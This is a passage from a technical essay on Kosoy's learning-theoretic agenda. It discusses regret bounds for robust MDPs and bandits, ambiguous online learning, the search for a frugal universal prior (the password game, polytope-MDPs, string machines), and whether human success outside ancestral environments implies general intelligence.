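These simpler laws are inequalities, which were so hard to learn on the sphere. They do less harm here because the agent has only $A$ actions to try in each state instead of a continuum of arms. The coefficient is about $\sqrt{HSA}\,\varepsilon$ and the estimator's inaccuracy about $HS^2$, up to logarithms, so regret is at most about

$$T\sqrt{HSA}\sqrt{\frac{HS^2}{T}}=H\sqrt{S^3AT}.$$

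Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave the best previous rate in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, for an agent that cannot see its opponents' actions. Their regret bound grows like $H^2(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ and does not depend on how many actions the opponents have.

### Why the benchmark is the maximin value

Research on adversarial learning usually compares the agent with the best fixed choice in hindsight. This standard is too demanding when the opponent's actions are hidden. Tian and colleagues proved that the number of episodes needed to meet it can then grow exponentially with episode length.

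For example, suppose the agent chooses between two buttons 50 times per episode, and the opponent gives a reward of 1 at the end only if the agent has entered a secret code. The agent's observations during the episode don't reveal whether its choices so far are correct. In hindsight, the policy that enters the code gets 1 in every episode, but the agent may have to try about $10^{15}$ codes to find it. The maximin value is 0 because the law allows the opponent to always withhold the reward, so an agent that never finds the code has no regret relative to that value.

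The lower standard also means that the agent may miss a reward it could have found. If the code had only three digits, one would want the agent to find it, but a regret bound for robust MDPs with a single state per step wouldn't require this. The class would need more states, so that its laws could depend on which digits the agent has entered.

### How many episodes the new bound needs

The better exponent helps only in the long run. Suppose an episode has 10 steps and there are 10 states and 5 actions. Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, while Appel and Kosoy scale rewards so that no law guarantees more than 1 per episode, so the older bound has to be divided by $H$ for a comparison. Without constants and logarithms, the older bound is then about $37\,T^{2/3}$ and the newer one about $707\sqrt T$. Per episode, they come to:

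| Episodes | Older bound | Newer bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 500,000 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 50 million | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 billion | 0.022 | 0.010 |

A bound of 1 or more guarantees nothing, so the newer bound is uninformative for the first $H^2S^3A=500{,}000$ episodes. It becomes tighter than the older bound only after $S^7A$, or 50 million, episodes. With 20 states instead of 10, that would take 6.4 billion episodes.

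The comparison also mixes two benchmarks. In a robust MDP, Murphy sees the agent's action before choosing the result. Suppose the agent and an opponent each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if they match. If they choose at the same time, the agent can guarantee 1/2 on average by tossing a coin. If the opponent sees the agent's choice first, the agent can guarantee nothing, so every policy has zero regret. For this reason, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* that Appel and Kosoy's bound does not directly apply to the games Tian and colleagues studied.

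Two papers from 2026 improved the rate for those games. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stricter benchmark, which takes the worst case only over the opponent's behaviours that actually occurred. If the opponent never changes its policy, regret against this benchmark is the same as ordinary regret, and for the paper's algorithm it grows like $\sqrt T$. Against opponents that change their policy the most, it grows like $T^{2/3}$.

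The rate of $T^{2/3}$ comes from relying on old data. Suppose an opponent causes no losses in a certain state for 990,000 episodes, then a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. By the end, the average loss in that state is only 0.01, so an agent that uses the average to decide whether to go there will hardly notice the change. If it forgets old data faster, it reacts sooner but makes more errors due to noise.

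The November paper achieves $\sqrt T$ regret against every opponent, even by the stricter benchmark. In the example with 10 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, its bound also happens to be about $707\sqrt T$ after the same rescaling. Its algorithm keeps a list of candidate tables, each with a predicted loss for every state and step, and evaluates each table as a whole. Nobody could run it for a million episodes in this example, because the limit on the number of tables is about $10^{700}$.

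Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient either, and they leave open whether a fast algorithm could achieve a similar rate. The algorithm also works in episodes, so the bound doesn't cover mistakes that last longer than an episode.

### A fast learner for a special case

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first fast algorithm with regret of about $\sqrt T$ for a class of robust linear bandits. The algorithm requires the set of arms and the set of outcomes each to be a ball, and the laws to be linear equations in the arm and the average outcome.

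Their learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that represents the combinations of arms and average outcomes it has learned to expect. A simple version plays the arm with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid for a block of $n$ rounds. If the average outcome lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it, which can happen only about $\log T$ times. The learner does not try to identify the true law. If the opponent behaves more regularly than the law requires, the learner never discovers what else the law allows and does not need to know it.

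A block with a surprising outcome can add up to $n$ to the regret, and any other block adds about $\sqrt n$. Total regret is therefore about $n+T/\sqrt n$, which is smallest when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$. An improved version, found by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ends a block as soon as the outcomes are surprising enough, which lowers the rate from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, this reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000, up to constants and logarithms.

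Slightly more general problems are intractable. If the outcomes are probabilities over a finite list of events instead of points in a ball, the problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm almost certainly doesn't exist. The same is true if the arms form a general polytope. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm for a known law is easy but learning the law is computationally hard.

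### Predicting sets of outcomes

All of these bounds concern total reward, so they share the hot stove problem, in which an agent that is lucky in other ways can keep repeating a mistake it should have learned to avoid. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction under a criterion where luck can't make up for mistakes. For each question, the true hypothesis specifies a set of possible answers. The learner also names a set, and then sees one answer. The learner succeeds only if its set contains that answer and includes nothing that the true hypothesis excludes.

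For example, someone learning Python's syntax should discover that the next character after "2=" at the start of a file has to be another equals sign, while many characters can follow "2==". A learner that names too few characters can miss the actual one, but naming every character is also a mistake when the syntax excludes some.

Kosoy proves that when the number of possible answers is finite, the number of mistakes over $N$ questions can only stay bounded, grow roughly like $\sqrt N$, or equal $N$ in the worst case, depending on the hypothesis class. Ordinary online learning of exact answers has no intermediate rate.

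The intermediate rate appears in a simple example. The answer to one special question is always 1, and the answer to any other question can be 0 or 1 each time. The learner does not know which question is special. If a question keeps getting the answer 1, it may be the special one, or the opponent may be waiting to answer 0 as soon as the learner predicts only 1.

A good compromise is to predict "0 or 1" for a question until its first $\sqrt N$ answers have all been 1, and only 1 after that. With 10,000 questions, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes on the special question before it starts predicting only 1. The opponent can also trick it into predicting only 1 for an ordinary question, but each trick takes 100 rounds, so this can happen at most 100 times. The total is at most 200 mistakes, and by Kosoy's lower bound, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

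Learning sets of answers can therefore be much harder than learning exact ones. With 1,000 hypotheses that each give a single yes-or-no answer to every question, a good learner makes at most about 10 mistakes, because it can follow the majority and each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses that give sets of answers, the worst case is 999 mistakes if there are enough questions. So far, Kosoy's theory covers only sets of definite answers and assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. The possible rates are still unknown for hypotheses that specify sets of probability distributions, as infra-Bayesian laws do.

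## Classes ranked by simplicity and limited by computing time

The classes with good learning rates are too narrow to describe much of the world. The Solomonoff prior covers every computable environment but is uncomputable. Kosoy hopes to find a prior in between that has most of the Solomonoff prior's breadth and that a real computer could use.

### Four demands

Kosoy calls the missing object a frugal universal prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes four demands of it:

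1. It gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.
2. It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
4. If there are no traps, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class with a good regret bound.

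The last demand is probably stricter than the third. An agent that learns the class must end up with a good policy for the true hypothesis, but an agent can plan for every hypothesis without knowing which one is true.

In the 2018 agenda, Kosoy distinguished two levels of feasibility. An algorithm is weakly feasible if its computing time is polynomial in the number of hypotheses, which usually makes it exponential in the length of their descriptions, and strongly feasible if its computing time is polynomial in that length. Descriptions of 20 bits allow about a million hypotheses, which a computer can check one by one, but descriptions of 300 bits allow about $10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Thompson sampling over a short list of small MDPs is weakly feasible. Strong feasibility was known only in narrow cases, such as environments with few states, and Kosoy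 planned to leave it until last.

The obvious way to make the Solomonoff prior usable is to limit how long its programs may run. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, for example, gives slow programs less weight. Such limits can make the prior computable, but the agent's problem typically remains intractable.

One obstacle is that prediction can be computationally infeasible. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. If they do, a short, fast program can stretch a 300-bit key into a long sequence that no feasible learner can distinguish from coin tosses. The program runs well within any reasonable time limit, so the class contains it, but no feasible learner can find it.

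Planning is another obstacle, because an environment that is easy to simulate can be hard to act well in. For example, a computer can quickly simulate a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), but finding a nearly optimal policy for one is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Kosoy suspects that time limits work badly because they have nothing to do with how a program is built from parts.

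### The password game

Even without traps or limits on computing time, a simple environment can take extremely long to learn. A natural hope is a regret bound of the form

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le C\,K^{\alpha}D^{\beta}T^{\gamma},\qquad\gamma<1,$$

where $K$ is the length of the environment's shortest description, $D$ is its diameter, and the other letters apart from $T$ are constants. The description length measures how much there is to learn, and in bandits Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy had proved a bound that grows like the square root of a similar quantity, the entropy of the prior.

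Kosoy's counterexample is a terminal that requires a password of $n$ binary digits. The agent enters one digit per round. If all $n$ are correct, the agent reaches a state where it receives a reward of 1 per round for as long as it chooses to stay. Otherwise the terminal clears without indicating which digits were wrong, and the agent starts again. There are no other rewards.

There are no traps, since the agent can always try again. The description consists of the rules, which take a fixed number of bits, and the $n$ digits of the password. The diameter is $2n-1$: an agent that has just entered a wrong first digit needs $n-1$ rounds to finish the attempt and $n$ more to enter the right password. But a random password can only be found by trying one after another:

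| Digits | Passwords | Diameter | Average rounds to find the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 19 | about 5,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 39 | about 10.5 million |
| 40 | about $10^{12}$ | 79 | about $2\times10^{13}$ |

With 20 digits and a million rounds, the agent has time for 50,000 attempts, so it has a 95 per cent chance of earning nothing. Its average regret over all passwords is about 976,000. If the rules take 100 bits to describe, all three exponents are 1/2, and $C=1$, the hoped-for bound would be about 68,000.

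The example rules out every bound of this form, whatever its constants. After $2^n$ rounds, the agent has tried at most one password in $n$, so its average regret is still close to $2^n$. The bound would be only a power of $n$ times $2^{\gamma n}$, which is far smaller when $n$ is large. The example doesn't contradict the bound for UCRL2, which depends on the number of states, because this game has more than a million states.

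Kosoy faults the guarantee rather than the agent, since no agent could do better. A bound that allowed regret to grow in proportion to $2^K$ would be just as weak for an environment whose long description consists of regularities that an agent could work out. Kosoy would prefer to separate the two kinds of information. In algorithmic statistics, the sophistication of an object is roughly the length of the structured part of its shortest description. Here the rules of the terminal are structure and the password is noise. Kosoy proposes, so far without proof, that a bound could then grow exponentially with the amount of noise but only polynomially with the amount of structure.

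Another option is to exclude such games. Ronca and De Giacomo study environments in which a finite automaton keeps track of the history. They assume that random actions have a good chance of reaching every state, which rules out the 20-digit game, where a random attempt succeeds about once in a million times. Kosoy considers the assumption too narrow for a general theory, though a useful place to start. It is hard to defend for real environments, where random actions seldom produce results that take many correct steps, such as a bridge or a cooked meal.

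### Planning when mistakes are permanent

Traps make planning hard even for a short list of simple hypotheses. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic MDPs with few states.

To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose an agent has to set 200 switches in order, each up or down, and has 1,000 equally likely hypotheses. Each hypothesis specifies three switches and a position for each. Once the agent puts any of the three in its specified position, it receives a reward of 1 every round from then on. If it gets all three wrong, it never receives any reward. Each hypothesis is an MDP with 202 states, and planning for any single one is trivial.

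The Bayes-optimal policy is the setting of the switches that succeeds under the most hypotheses. The agent learns nothing useful along the way, because the only positive feedback it can get is that it has already succeeded. Finding the optimal setting is maximum satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem. Random settings succeed under 7/8 of the hypotheses on average, and doing noticeably better is NP-hard in general, even when some setting would succeed under all of them.

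If the agent could start again after a failure, it could set the switches at random each time and would need only 8/7 attempts on average, whichever hypothesis was true. This is a good reason to treat learnable classes separately, as Kosoy does, but it doesn't help with a world that contains traps.

Kosoy has suggested looking for approximation algorithms, and also for what she calls metacognitive agents, which can run programs of their choice and learn from the outputs. Running a program rarely does permanent harm, so such an agent can learn about computations by trial and error even if the outside world is full of traps. What it learns might help it plan well for the problems it actually meets, but it can't remove the worst-case hardness.

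### Environments built from independent parts

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects, so a practical agent has to exploit some structure in its environment. Kosoy therefore wants a language that can describe only environments where planning is manageable, however long the description.

Compositional polytope-MDPs are one candidate. They are built from small communicating MDPs, which can be combined in two ways. One way is to place the parts side by side without any interaction, like a person's exercise routine and research plans. With 30 parts of ten states each, the whole environment has $10^{30}$ states, but its description lists only 300. If the total reward is a weighted sum of the parts' rewards, a planner can solve the 30 ten-state problems separately.

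The other operation puts a fast process inside a slow one. Suppose a person's activities change from day to day, while their fitness changes over months and depends only on the proportion of days spent exercising. A planner can calculate how much a higher proportion is worth in the long run, then plan individual days as if exercise were valuable in itself. Kosoy regards this as a way to formalise instrumental goals. The possible long-run proportions form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, which gives the language its name.

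Under some conditions on the rewards, the time needed to find an optimal policy is polynomial in the length of the description. This meets the third demand, and the language also provides a natural measure of simplicity. But a planning algorithm requires a model of the environment, and Kosoy's proposal leaves open how much data an agent needs to learn one. The language is still too limited for the second demand. Two people in conversation react to each other within seconds, so they are neither independent nor on different timescales. One would have to model them as a single block, and the number of states would again grow quickly.

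### String machines

String machines are a more expressive candidate. They consist of transducers, devices that read a string of symbols, move between states and write an output. One transducer's output can serve as another's input.

Connecting several small machines can require far fewer states than using one large machine. To check whether a string's length is divisible by each of the first ten primes, ten separate automata need 129 states in total, while a single automaton needs about 6.5 billion. Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024), in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, argue that practical learning algorithms must exploit some saving of this kind, because they have far too little memory to handle the full number of states.

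Cataltepe and Kosoy control running time by assigning a size to every input and output. They prove that, under a mild condition on how sizes are measured, the size of a finite-state transducer's output is at most a constant multiple of the size of its inputs, plus another constant. These multiples compound along a chain, so 30 transducers that each double their input produce an output about a billion times the size of the original input. They show that the total amount of input the transducers process stays polynomial in the length of the chain if only a logarithmic number of them multiply their input, each by a bounded factor, and the rest add at most a polynomial amount. In a chain of 1,000, for example, ten transducers could double their input, which would multiply its size by 1,024 overall.

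A component called a meta-vertex makes the language more powerful by taking a string machine as input and running it. The language can then recognise palindromes, words that read the same in both directions. A finite automaton can't do this for words of every length, because it would have to store an arbitrarily long first half. A string machine can read the word and build a second machine with one component per letter, arranged in reverse order. Each component deletes the first remaining letter if it matches its own and reports an error otherwise. The meta-vertex runs this second machine on the original word, which is completely deleted only if it is a palindrome.

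Without a meta-vertex, string machines probably recognise only what finite automata can, but Cataltepe and Kosoy have only sketched a proof. They have not determined what machines with a meta-vertex can recognise, and their results cover only deterministic machines. An environment usually involves chance, so a prior for agents needs the probabilistic version. The paper contains no algorithm for planning or learning with string machines. It shows how to limit the computation needed to run a hypothesis, which is necessary for a frugal prior but far from sufficient.

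A third candidate, infra-Bayesian logic, would describe laws in a language that combines logic with probability. The version best suited to reinforcement learning isn't yet fully defined.

### Progress since 2023

In a later review of the 2023 agenda, Kosoy wrote that the search for a frugal language was "still very much open". She praised the work on string machines as an elegant way to account for computing time, and mentioned an unpublished draft on polytope-MDPs by researchers she had mentored. Metacognitive agents had come to seem more important to her, but they still lacked a thorough analysis.

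Kosoy also saw possible links to the mathematics of how systems combine. In *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu (2025) apply similar tools to reinforcement learning. They use category theory to study how to combine MDPs that represent tasks, aiming to make task specifications modular and safe.

The theory of ambiguous online learning from the previous section is the one new result promised in the review as a step toward a frugal language. In the worst case, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of hypotheses, and so exponentially with the length of their descriptions, much as in the password game.

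The guarantee is better over shorter periods, because every finite class also has a bound that grows roughly like $\sqrt N$ over $N$ questions. Kosoy shows that the bound's coefficient depends on two dimensions of the class. One is at most the length of the descriptions in bits, and the other is at most the number of possible answers. A learner can therefore do well long before it could eliminate the false hypotheses one by one. The theorem limits mistakes but not computing time, so it is only a step towards meeting the fourth demand.

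### Deep learning as an existing answer

Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep learning algorithms, such as those that train transformers, already learn a frugal universal prior. They succeed in practice despite worst-case hardness, which suggests that they cross the gap between weak and strong feasibility on the problems people care about. A rigorous theory of deep learning might then reveal this prior.

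Kosoy gives this route lower priority because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough might make AI systems more capable. Another reviewer of the agenda saw promise in combining it with singular learning theory, which studies why neural networks tend to learn simple solutions.

Until someone describes that prior, nobody can say in which environments a trained system is guaranteed to do well. Deep learning may also satisfy only weaker requirements that happen to be enough for the tasks people have tried.

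### Does learning require simulation?

The third demand reflects a view Kosoy has held for years. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy argued that an agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so they must be computationally simpler than the agent. Vinayak Pathak, who has written papers on classical learning theory, doubts that learning requires this.

Pathak's example is the pair of hard-to-compute functions on networks from the section on partial descriptions. A learner can tell the two functions apart with a single question. Pathak concludes that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the whole class, not of the individual hypotheses.

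The password game is the opposite case, and it supports the same conclusion. Every hypothesis in the game is trivial to simulate, and planning for a known password is just as easy, but learning the class takes exponentially long.

However, a learner can identify the right hypothesis and still be unable to act well on it. Suppose it has discovered that the function gives the size of a network's maximum clique, the largest fully linked group, and now earns a reward for each correct value on networks of 1,000 points. The definition of regret ignores computing time, so the best policy for this hypothesis is always right. The learner knows the environment fully but can't compute the answers, so it has high regret. It is therefore reasonable to require feasible planning for agents, even if learning in Pathak's sense doesn't need it.

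The reply to Pathak under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* dismissed such examples as contrived, but it also gave a reason to doubt that a practical class could describe the universe exactly. People build learning algorithms because they don't know much of what the agent will need, and because writing down even what they do know would take too long, so the hypothesis class must be very broad and contain little specific information. This argument is convincing about exact descriptions, but Pathak's point still matters for designing a frugal prior. Limiting the complexity of each hypothesis makes planning possible, but the class as a whole needs a separate limit to be learnable.

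## Human success outside the environment of evolution

Nobody has described a class of environments that is broad enough for the real world and learnable by a practical agent. Yet people cope with many situations their ancestors never met. Humans are the best-known example of general intelligence, and both sides of the dispute over generality cite them. Kosoy thinks human achievements suggest that intelligence comes with a guarantee over a broad class. Her critics think it may be enough that evolution equipped people for this one world.

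### From berries to rockets

Evolution selected early humans for tasks like gathering berries and running away from lions, yet their descendants write code and design rockets. Programming is only about three generations old, so evolution has had no time to adapt anyone to it, and programmers must be using abilities that evolved for other reasons. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some performance guarantee for each environment in a class. If an agent were merely good on average over ancestral conditions, there would be no particular reason to expect it to succeed at rocket design.

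Kosoy put the argument in terms of probability in the online discussion of her 2018 agenda. She compared two views of intelligence. The first is that it is a simple algorithm that can solve any problem in some very broad domain, and the second is that it is a large collection of unrelated algorithms, each suited to its own problem. Suppose that evolution searches by trial and error for something that solves the problems of prehistoric life. On the first view, the search has a fair chance of finding the general algorithm, because simple algorithms turn up relatively often, and that algorithm will then solve the other problems in the domain too. On the second view, the search will find something that solves the prehistoric problems and almost nothing else, since it is about as unlikely to solve a much larger set as an algorithm picked at random. The moon landing, which was not one of the problems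 of prehistoric life, is therefore much more likely on the first view.

To see how strong this evidence could be, suppose that success as broad as ours has a probability of 10 per cent on the first view and one in a million on the second. Observing such success would multiply the odds in favour of the first view by 100,000. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against a simple algorithm would end at 100 to 1 in favour.

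These invented figures overstate Kosoy's confidence. She was less confident that intelligence has a simple algorithm than that it has a mathematical theory, and such a theory might show that no simple algorithm exists.

### Many broadly useful innovations

One participant objected that the human brain looks like an enormous kludge, so human success should count against a simple algorithm. Kosoy agreed that trial and error had produced the brain, but said it could still contain a simple mathematical core, perhaps inefficient and full of bugs, surrounded by a lot of older machinery.

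A more serious reply was that a third view is more plausible than either of these. Intelligence may consist of many innovations, each of which helps a little across a fairly broad range of tasks. The human body seems to work this way. No single principle explains everything people can do with their hands, but the body doesn't have a separate device for each task either. If broad success has a probability of 5 per cent under this third view, the moon landing favours a simple algorithm over it by only 2 to 1.

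Kosoy answered that the body does have a simple core: a spine, two jointed arms, two jointed legs, and hands with fingers. This is probably enough to do nearly everything people can do physically, though less efficiently. She found the third view plausible, but thought only a few of the innovations would matter on a coarse measure of performance that ignores polynomial differences in computing time and logarithmic factors in regret.

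This brings the two positions close together, since a few broadly useful innovations could be the core. But Kosoy's measure is coarse and leaves out differences that determine whether an animal survives. If one learner's regret is $\sqrt T$ and another's is $1{,}000\sqrt T$, the second needs a million times as many rounds to reach the same average regret. Evolution selects on such differences, so an account of human success probably has to include many of the details that the measure omits.

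Psychologists have a similar dispute. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers contrasts the Bayesian approach, which appears to treat the brain as close to optimal at learning the statistics of its surroundings, with the older idea of perception as a "bag of tricks" that work well enough. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (Levy, 2023) argues that Bayesian models cannot establish that people are rational in the Bayesian sense, because the models rely on approximations. This makes it harder to use people as examples of Bayes-optimal agents. It matters less to Kosoy's argument, because a regret bound concerns results, and crude rules can have low regret, as some of the rules for slot machines do.

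Whether people count as general also depends on whether one looks at their skills or at how they learn them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that evolution made humans much better at some tasks than others, depending on what mattered to their ancestors. Quintin Pope replied in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that the learning process evolution gave people is nevertheless fairly general. Byrnes similarly argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that the cortex largely learns from scratch, while evolved mechanisms in the hypothalamus and brainstem ultimately ground all human motivation. If he is right, evolution cannot have built ready-made solutions into the cortex. That counts against the view that intelligence is a set of unrelated tricks, but not against the third view, because a learning process can itself contain many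 separate innovations.

### Did evolution choose the prior?

The critic who had argued with Kosoy about traps offered a different explanation of human success. It involves an agent somewhat like AIXI, but able to live inside the world it models, whose behaviour depends on the prior it starts with. If some simple prior makes such an agent do well in our world, evolution may well find that prior and keep it, since evolution tries many priors and there are many simple ones to try. The resulting animal does well on average over the worlds that are likely under its prior, and it needs no guarantee for each world in a class.

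Kosoy replied that such an animal's success in our particular world would be a coincidence. She also wanted to explain why intelligent agents outcompete those that rely on instinct, and why general intelligence could evolve in such a restricted environment. Both are easier to understand if intelligence works in all or most environments of a certain kind.

The critic replied that selection already removes the coincidence, but came to agree with part of Kosoy's point. Evolution can only find a simple prior that works if one exists, and the critic accepted that the existence of such a prior in our universe needs an explanation, which Bayesian theory does not provide. An agent with unlimited computing power could be born knowing physics, if physics is simple enough. There is no similar argument for agents with limited computing power, which have to use rougher descriptions of the world. Adding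 that the world is compressible does not help much, since that largely restates what needs explaining.

They disagreed about what should follow. The critic expected learning theory to yield ideas about which prior to use, but not an algorithm one could trust with major decisions.

Kosoy accepted that evolution should supply a good prior, which she described as a lossy compression of physics that covers the patterns an agent with limited computing power can use. This prior would have to be simple, or evolution would be unlikely to find it, and it would have to give the true environment a high probability. It would also have to be at least approximately learnable, because a high probability for the truth does not ensure good behaviour. In the two-button case, an agent can give the true environment a probability of 1/2, which is extremely high for a prior, and still expect to lose half the available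 reward.

The last condition is the important one because evolution selects priors only through the behavior they produce. An animal with an excellent model of its surroundings but no feasible way to act on that model leaves no more descendants than one with a bad model.

For pure prediction, there is little difference between having a good prior and having a guarantee over a class. *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* shows that for any predictor and any class of sources, however large, some Bayesian predictor does nearly as well on every source in the class. Its extra total loss over $n$ observations grows only like $\log n$. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so the extra loss over a million observations is tiny. A predictor with a guarantee over a class therefore always has a Bayesian counterpart with a suitable prior, and the two explanations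 of human success can both be true. But a prior that works in our world need not work in any other, so the critic can accept the theorem without accepting Kosoy's conclusion. The theorem also does not cover actions that change what happens next.

Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that evolution selected the relevant prior. People went to the moon using concepts that nobody had in prehistoric times, so somebody had to invent them. Byrnes compares inventing concepts to playing a video game. A thinker tries out ideas, finds some of them rewarding and learns which kinds to pursue, even while lying motionless in bed. He doubts that an agent could reach human-level invention merely by adjusting the probabilities of a list of hypotheses. If he is right, evolution produced agents that could construct good hypotheses, and they did most of the constructing later.

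*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls the non-realizable setting the most realistic one because the world is so complex. This is right about the agent's ignorance, but it does not explain how the agent gets its partial models, which Byrnes considers the hardest step. The mathematician who raised the hot stove problem had a related reservation, that infra-Bayesianism describes an ideal which real agents will at best approximate, as they do the Bayesian ideal. Humans succeed as such approximations, so a theorem about ideal agents explains their success only with a further argument that the approximation keeps the guarantee.

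### What one species can show

Formally, an environment is a rule for the whole of history, so humans have only ever faced one. In it, the savannah came first and the cities later, under the same laws of physics. Success in both is therefore success in a single environment, and a class with one member is trivially learnable. For Kosoy's argument to work, gathering food and writing code must count as separate environments. This is reasonable, because people face them as separate problems, but every example still comes from our world.

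Regret also requires a fixed measure of reward. Evolution selected people roughly for how many descendants they leave, and by that measure landing on the moon achieved very little. It counts as a success because people wanted to do it. Human history is therefore good evidence that people can pursue new goals in new surroundings, but weaker evidence that any learner kept its regret low by a single fixed measure.

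Selection effects weaken the argument further, because only a species with fairly general intelligence can ask why it is intelligent. Suppose that each of ten million lineages had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming generally intelligent by luck. The chance that at least one would do so is more than 99.99 per cent, so the odds of 100 to 1 calculated above would largely disappear. Kosoy's argument holds only if the chance for each lineage was far lower than one in a million. She thought it was, and compared it with the chance that a random algorithm would solve everything. But the true chance depends on how many different ways there are to be intelligent, which nobody knows.

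Selection does not explain everything. A species needs language and some curiosity to wonder about its own intelligence, but it doesn't need to be able to sequence genomes or prove theorems about square-free numbers. People can also do these things, which suggests that all these abilities have a common source, whether one algorithm or a set of broadly useful innovations.

Many other animals can learn, yet they often fail to cope when humans change their habitats. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest horizon, which used to be the sea and is now sometimes a lit road. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, and such traps can devastate whole populations. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* explains that learning does not always help, because an animal may wrongly avoid something useful or fail to avoid something harmful, and both errors can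 be hard to correct. A bird that never approaches a new food, for instance, cannot discover that it is safe. The ability to learn is therefore not enough for success in a new environment, and any guarantee that explains human success has to depend on something most other learners lack.

Veit and Browning (2024) trace the evolution of meta-learning, the ability to learn how to learn, from simple animals to humans. If this ability has been evolving for that long, it developed in many habitats, and human success in new environments depends less on an ability evolved in one narrow environment than Kosoy's examples suggest. That would make a general learning ability less surprising, but it would also mean that the ability evolved to fit a broader set of problems.

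Much of what people achieve depends on other people. *The Roots of Rationality* identifies six processes that produce adaptive behaviour: thinking, learning, development, market selection, cultural evolution and genetic evolution. Only the first three take place within an individual. A person born 50,000 years ago probably had much the same brain as an astronaut but could not have left the Earth. The critic made a similar point in 2018, describing history as a process of summarising data, building models and passing them on. A regret bound could still apply to this whole process, but the learner would then be humanity, which took something like 300,000 years to reach the moon, and that is consistent with a very weak bound.

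Pope's account of training raises another doubt, because he counts a person's lifetime experiences as the training data and leaves out evolutionary history. A programmer has practised programming for years, so writing code falls within that training. This removes much of the mystery of how ancient skills came to work in new surroundings. A regret bound over a class would explain why the same learning process works for so many subjects, which Pope's account leaves open.

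Human success, like the success of deep learning, is decent evidence that some broad and useful class exists, but it doesn't show where the boundaries of that class lie. Any class that contains the problems people have solved is consistent with the evidence, from a list of those problems to all recoverable computable environments. People cannot guess long random passwords or undo good encryption without the key, but neither can any other feasible learner, so human failures narrow the choice only slightly.

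### Choosing a class by its physics

If the class cannot be identified from behaviour, it might be identified from regularities in the world. The critic listed several, such as laws that act locally and effects that soon dissipate, to try to explain why people can avoid so many traps. Kosoy guesses that processes on different scales largely decouple, which would be another such regularity. A natural choice is the class of all environments with these features.

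Locality is one such feature, and it can greatly reduce how much an agent has to learn. A ring of 100 switches, each up or down, has far too many states for a learner to visit them all. But if each switch's next position depends only on its current position and those of its two neighbours, the learner needs just 8 probabilities per switch for each action, or 800 in all. If the same law applies everywhere on the ring, the learner needs only 8 probabilities for each action, and each round provides 100 observations of that law.

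The smaller class is still fairly general. It contains every choice of the 8 probabilities and every starting arrangement, and a law of this form could roughly describe a spreading fire, a rumour or a queue of cars. Most of its members look nothing like our world. An agent with a regret bound over the class would have a guarantee in every member, while a world-specific agent has one only where its designer's knowledge is correct.

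Someone had to look at our world to choose these features, but that does not determine how much the class contains. By the "no free lunch" theorem, every useful class has to assume something. The concern that the class is too specific to our world becomes stronger as the features become more detailed. If we added the strength of gravity, then the composition of the atmosphere, and finally a map of the Earth, the class would at some point become a world-specific prior, though there is no sharp boundary. A reasonable test is whether the features would still help an agent that woke up on an unfamiliar planet, as locality would but a map of the Earth would not.

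A more serious problem is that these features are not yet enough to make a class learnable. A switch that locks permanently once pushed down obeys a local law, but pushing it down may be a trap. Even without traps, finding the best policy for a large system of local parts can be infeasible, so Kosoy also wants a language whose structure makes planning manageable.

Dissipation is meant to deal with traps, but it is only partly true of our world, where irreversible changes happen all the time. Kosoy suggested that the world may still be effectively reversible if it has a reliable long-term source of usable energy, such as the sun. She also allowed for permanent damage, provided it stays in one place and there is enough room elsewhere. This covers a burnt field but might not cover a collapsed climate.

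Even worst-case planning seems to assume something about the world. In a later discussion of infra-Bayesianism, one commenter pointed out that unexplained disturbances usually do harm, because an agent's plans depend on order that random change tends to destroy. Assuming the worst is then a fair approximation. But in a world already worse than a wasteland, such as an old minefield, random disturbances could improve things, and an agent that expected the worst from them would misjudge its situation.

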